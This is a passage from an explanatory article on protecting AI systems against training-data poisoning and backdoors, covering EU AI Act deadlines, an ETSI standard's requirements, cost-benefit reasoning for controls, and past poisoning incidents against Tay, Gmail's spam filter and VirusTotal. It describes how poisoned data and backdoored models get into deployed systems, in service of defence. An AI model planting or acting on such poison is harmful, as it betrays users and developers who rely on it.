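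A system on the market before the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly, so a company could release a weakly protected system just before that date and lawfully keep selling it unchanged. However, providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

The delay doesn't affect duties that already apply to general-purpose AI models, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes. Those include cybersecurity duties under Article 55 for the most capable models. The appliance company's assistant probably wouldn't count as high-risk, so Article 15 wouldn't apply to it even after 2027.

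### What official guidance advises

The 2023 guidelines, the NSA guidance and the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues are advice. The taxonomy's current edition, from March 2025, states that it has no legal force. ETSI's document is a European standard, adopted in December 2025. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish it and withdraw any conflicting national standards. Companies can choose whether to follow it, unless a contract or law requires them to. It builds on the 2023 guidelines and a British code of practice, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*.

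In the standard, "shall" marks a requirement for anyone who claims to meet it, and "should" marks a recommendation:

| What ETSI asks for | Wording |
|---|---|
| Record how and where the developer obtained public training data, and how it used the data | Shall |
| Include the web address and the date of collection | Should |
| Repeat data checks when user feedback leads to a revised model | Shall |
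| Publish hashes of model components that others receive | Shall |
| Test major updates as if they were new models | Should |
| Make sure that operators can restore a known good state | Should |

ETSI requires developers to record their public sources because they will probably discover poison only after training, "if at all". By the same reasoning, ETSI should also require restoring a good version, since a developer who discovers poison late will need one. Without addresses or dates, a record of sources would be much less useful for checking whether a particular poisoned page got into the data.

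### Objections

Early security costs money and slows development, and most threats in this field have so far appeared only in experiments. The 2023 guidelines state that building in security takes "significant resources" throughout a system's life. They also state that it prevents costly redesigns later, but give no figures.

The answer depends on the control. A simple rule is that a control pays for itself if

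chance of needing it > cost of the control / loss it would prevent

If account codes cost the appliance company €5,000 to keep and would save it €200,000 after an attack, they are worth keeping when the chance of an attack is above 2.5%. Saving checkpoints and recording web addresses cost so little that they are easy to justify. Having people read an entire pretraining corpus would be unreasonably expensive.

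Known incidents also suggest that a company with a small budget should probably protect its feedback loop before worrying about rare backdoors in its pretraining data. Vassilev and colleagues list three real cases, all involving systems that kept learning after release. One is Tay, although it is unclear how much of its abusive language Tay learned from users. In another, attackers sent millions of emails to try to corrupt Gmail's spam filter. In the third, someone submitted near-copies of a family of ransomware to mislead VirusTotal, a service that classifies malware.

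**Strict rules on sources would exclude useful open data.** Forums, volunteer projects and small websites contain knowledge that official sources lack, especially in languages with little text online. Excluding publicly editable pages made research agents' reports worse. Accepting only widely repeated claims would discard a correct repair tip that appears on a single hobbyist's blog. Requiring contributors to identify themselves could also deter people with good reasons to stay anonymous.

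A developer can limit how it uses open data without excluding all of it. For example, it could use forums for pretraining, with records and stricter filters, but keep them out of the much smaller fine-tuning set. This sacrifices less data than excluding forums entirely, but some risk remains because backdoors can enter through pretraining data too. For a general-purpose model, some exposure to strangers' text is probably unavoidable.

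**Small developers can't inspect the models they depend on.** The appliance company can plan its ratings carefully and still start with a poisoned checkpoint. The 2023 guidelines say that users of AI components often lack the information or expertise to judge the risks, and make suppliers responsible for protecting them. The NSA guidance advises customers to ask for certification that a model's training data contained no *known* compromised data. But a supplier that never checked for poisoned data could honestly sign that certification.

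ETSI lets companies that run AI systems use poorly documented models if they give a reason in writing, such as the lack of another supplier. They must also assess the risk and add other protections. This exception is realistic, but the written explanation could become a routine form that every small company fills in.

A more practical approach is to treat any borrowed model as untrusted, as Vassilev and colleagues suggest, and design the rest of the system to limit the damage it can do. The company could let its assistant look up an order but require an employee to approve refunds. This works wherever the poison came from, and a small company can do it without seeing any training data. But it wouldn't stop the assistant from giving a customer dangerous advice about a faulty kettle.
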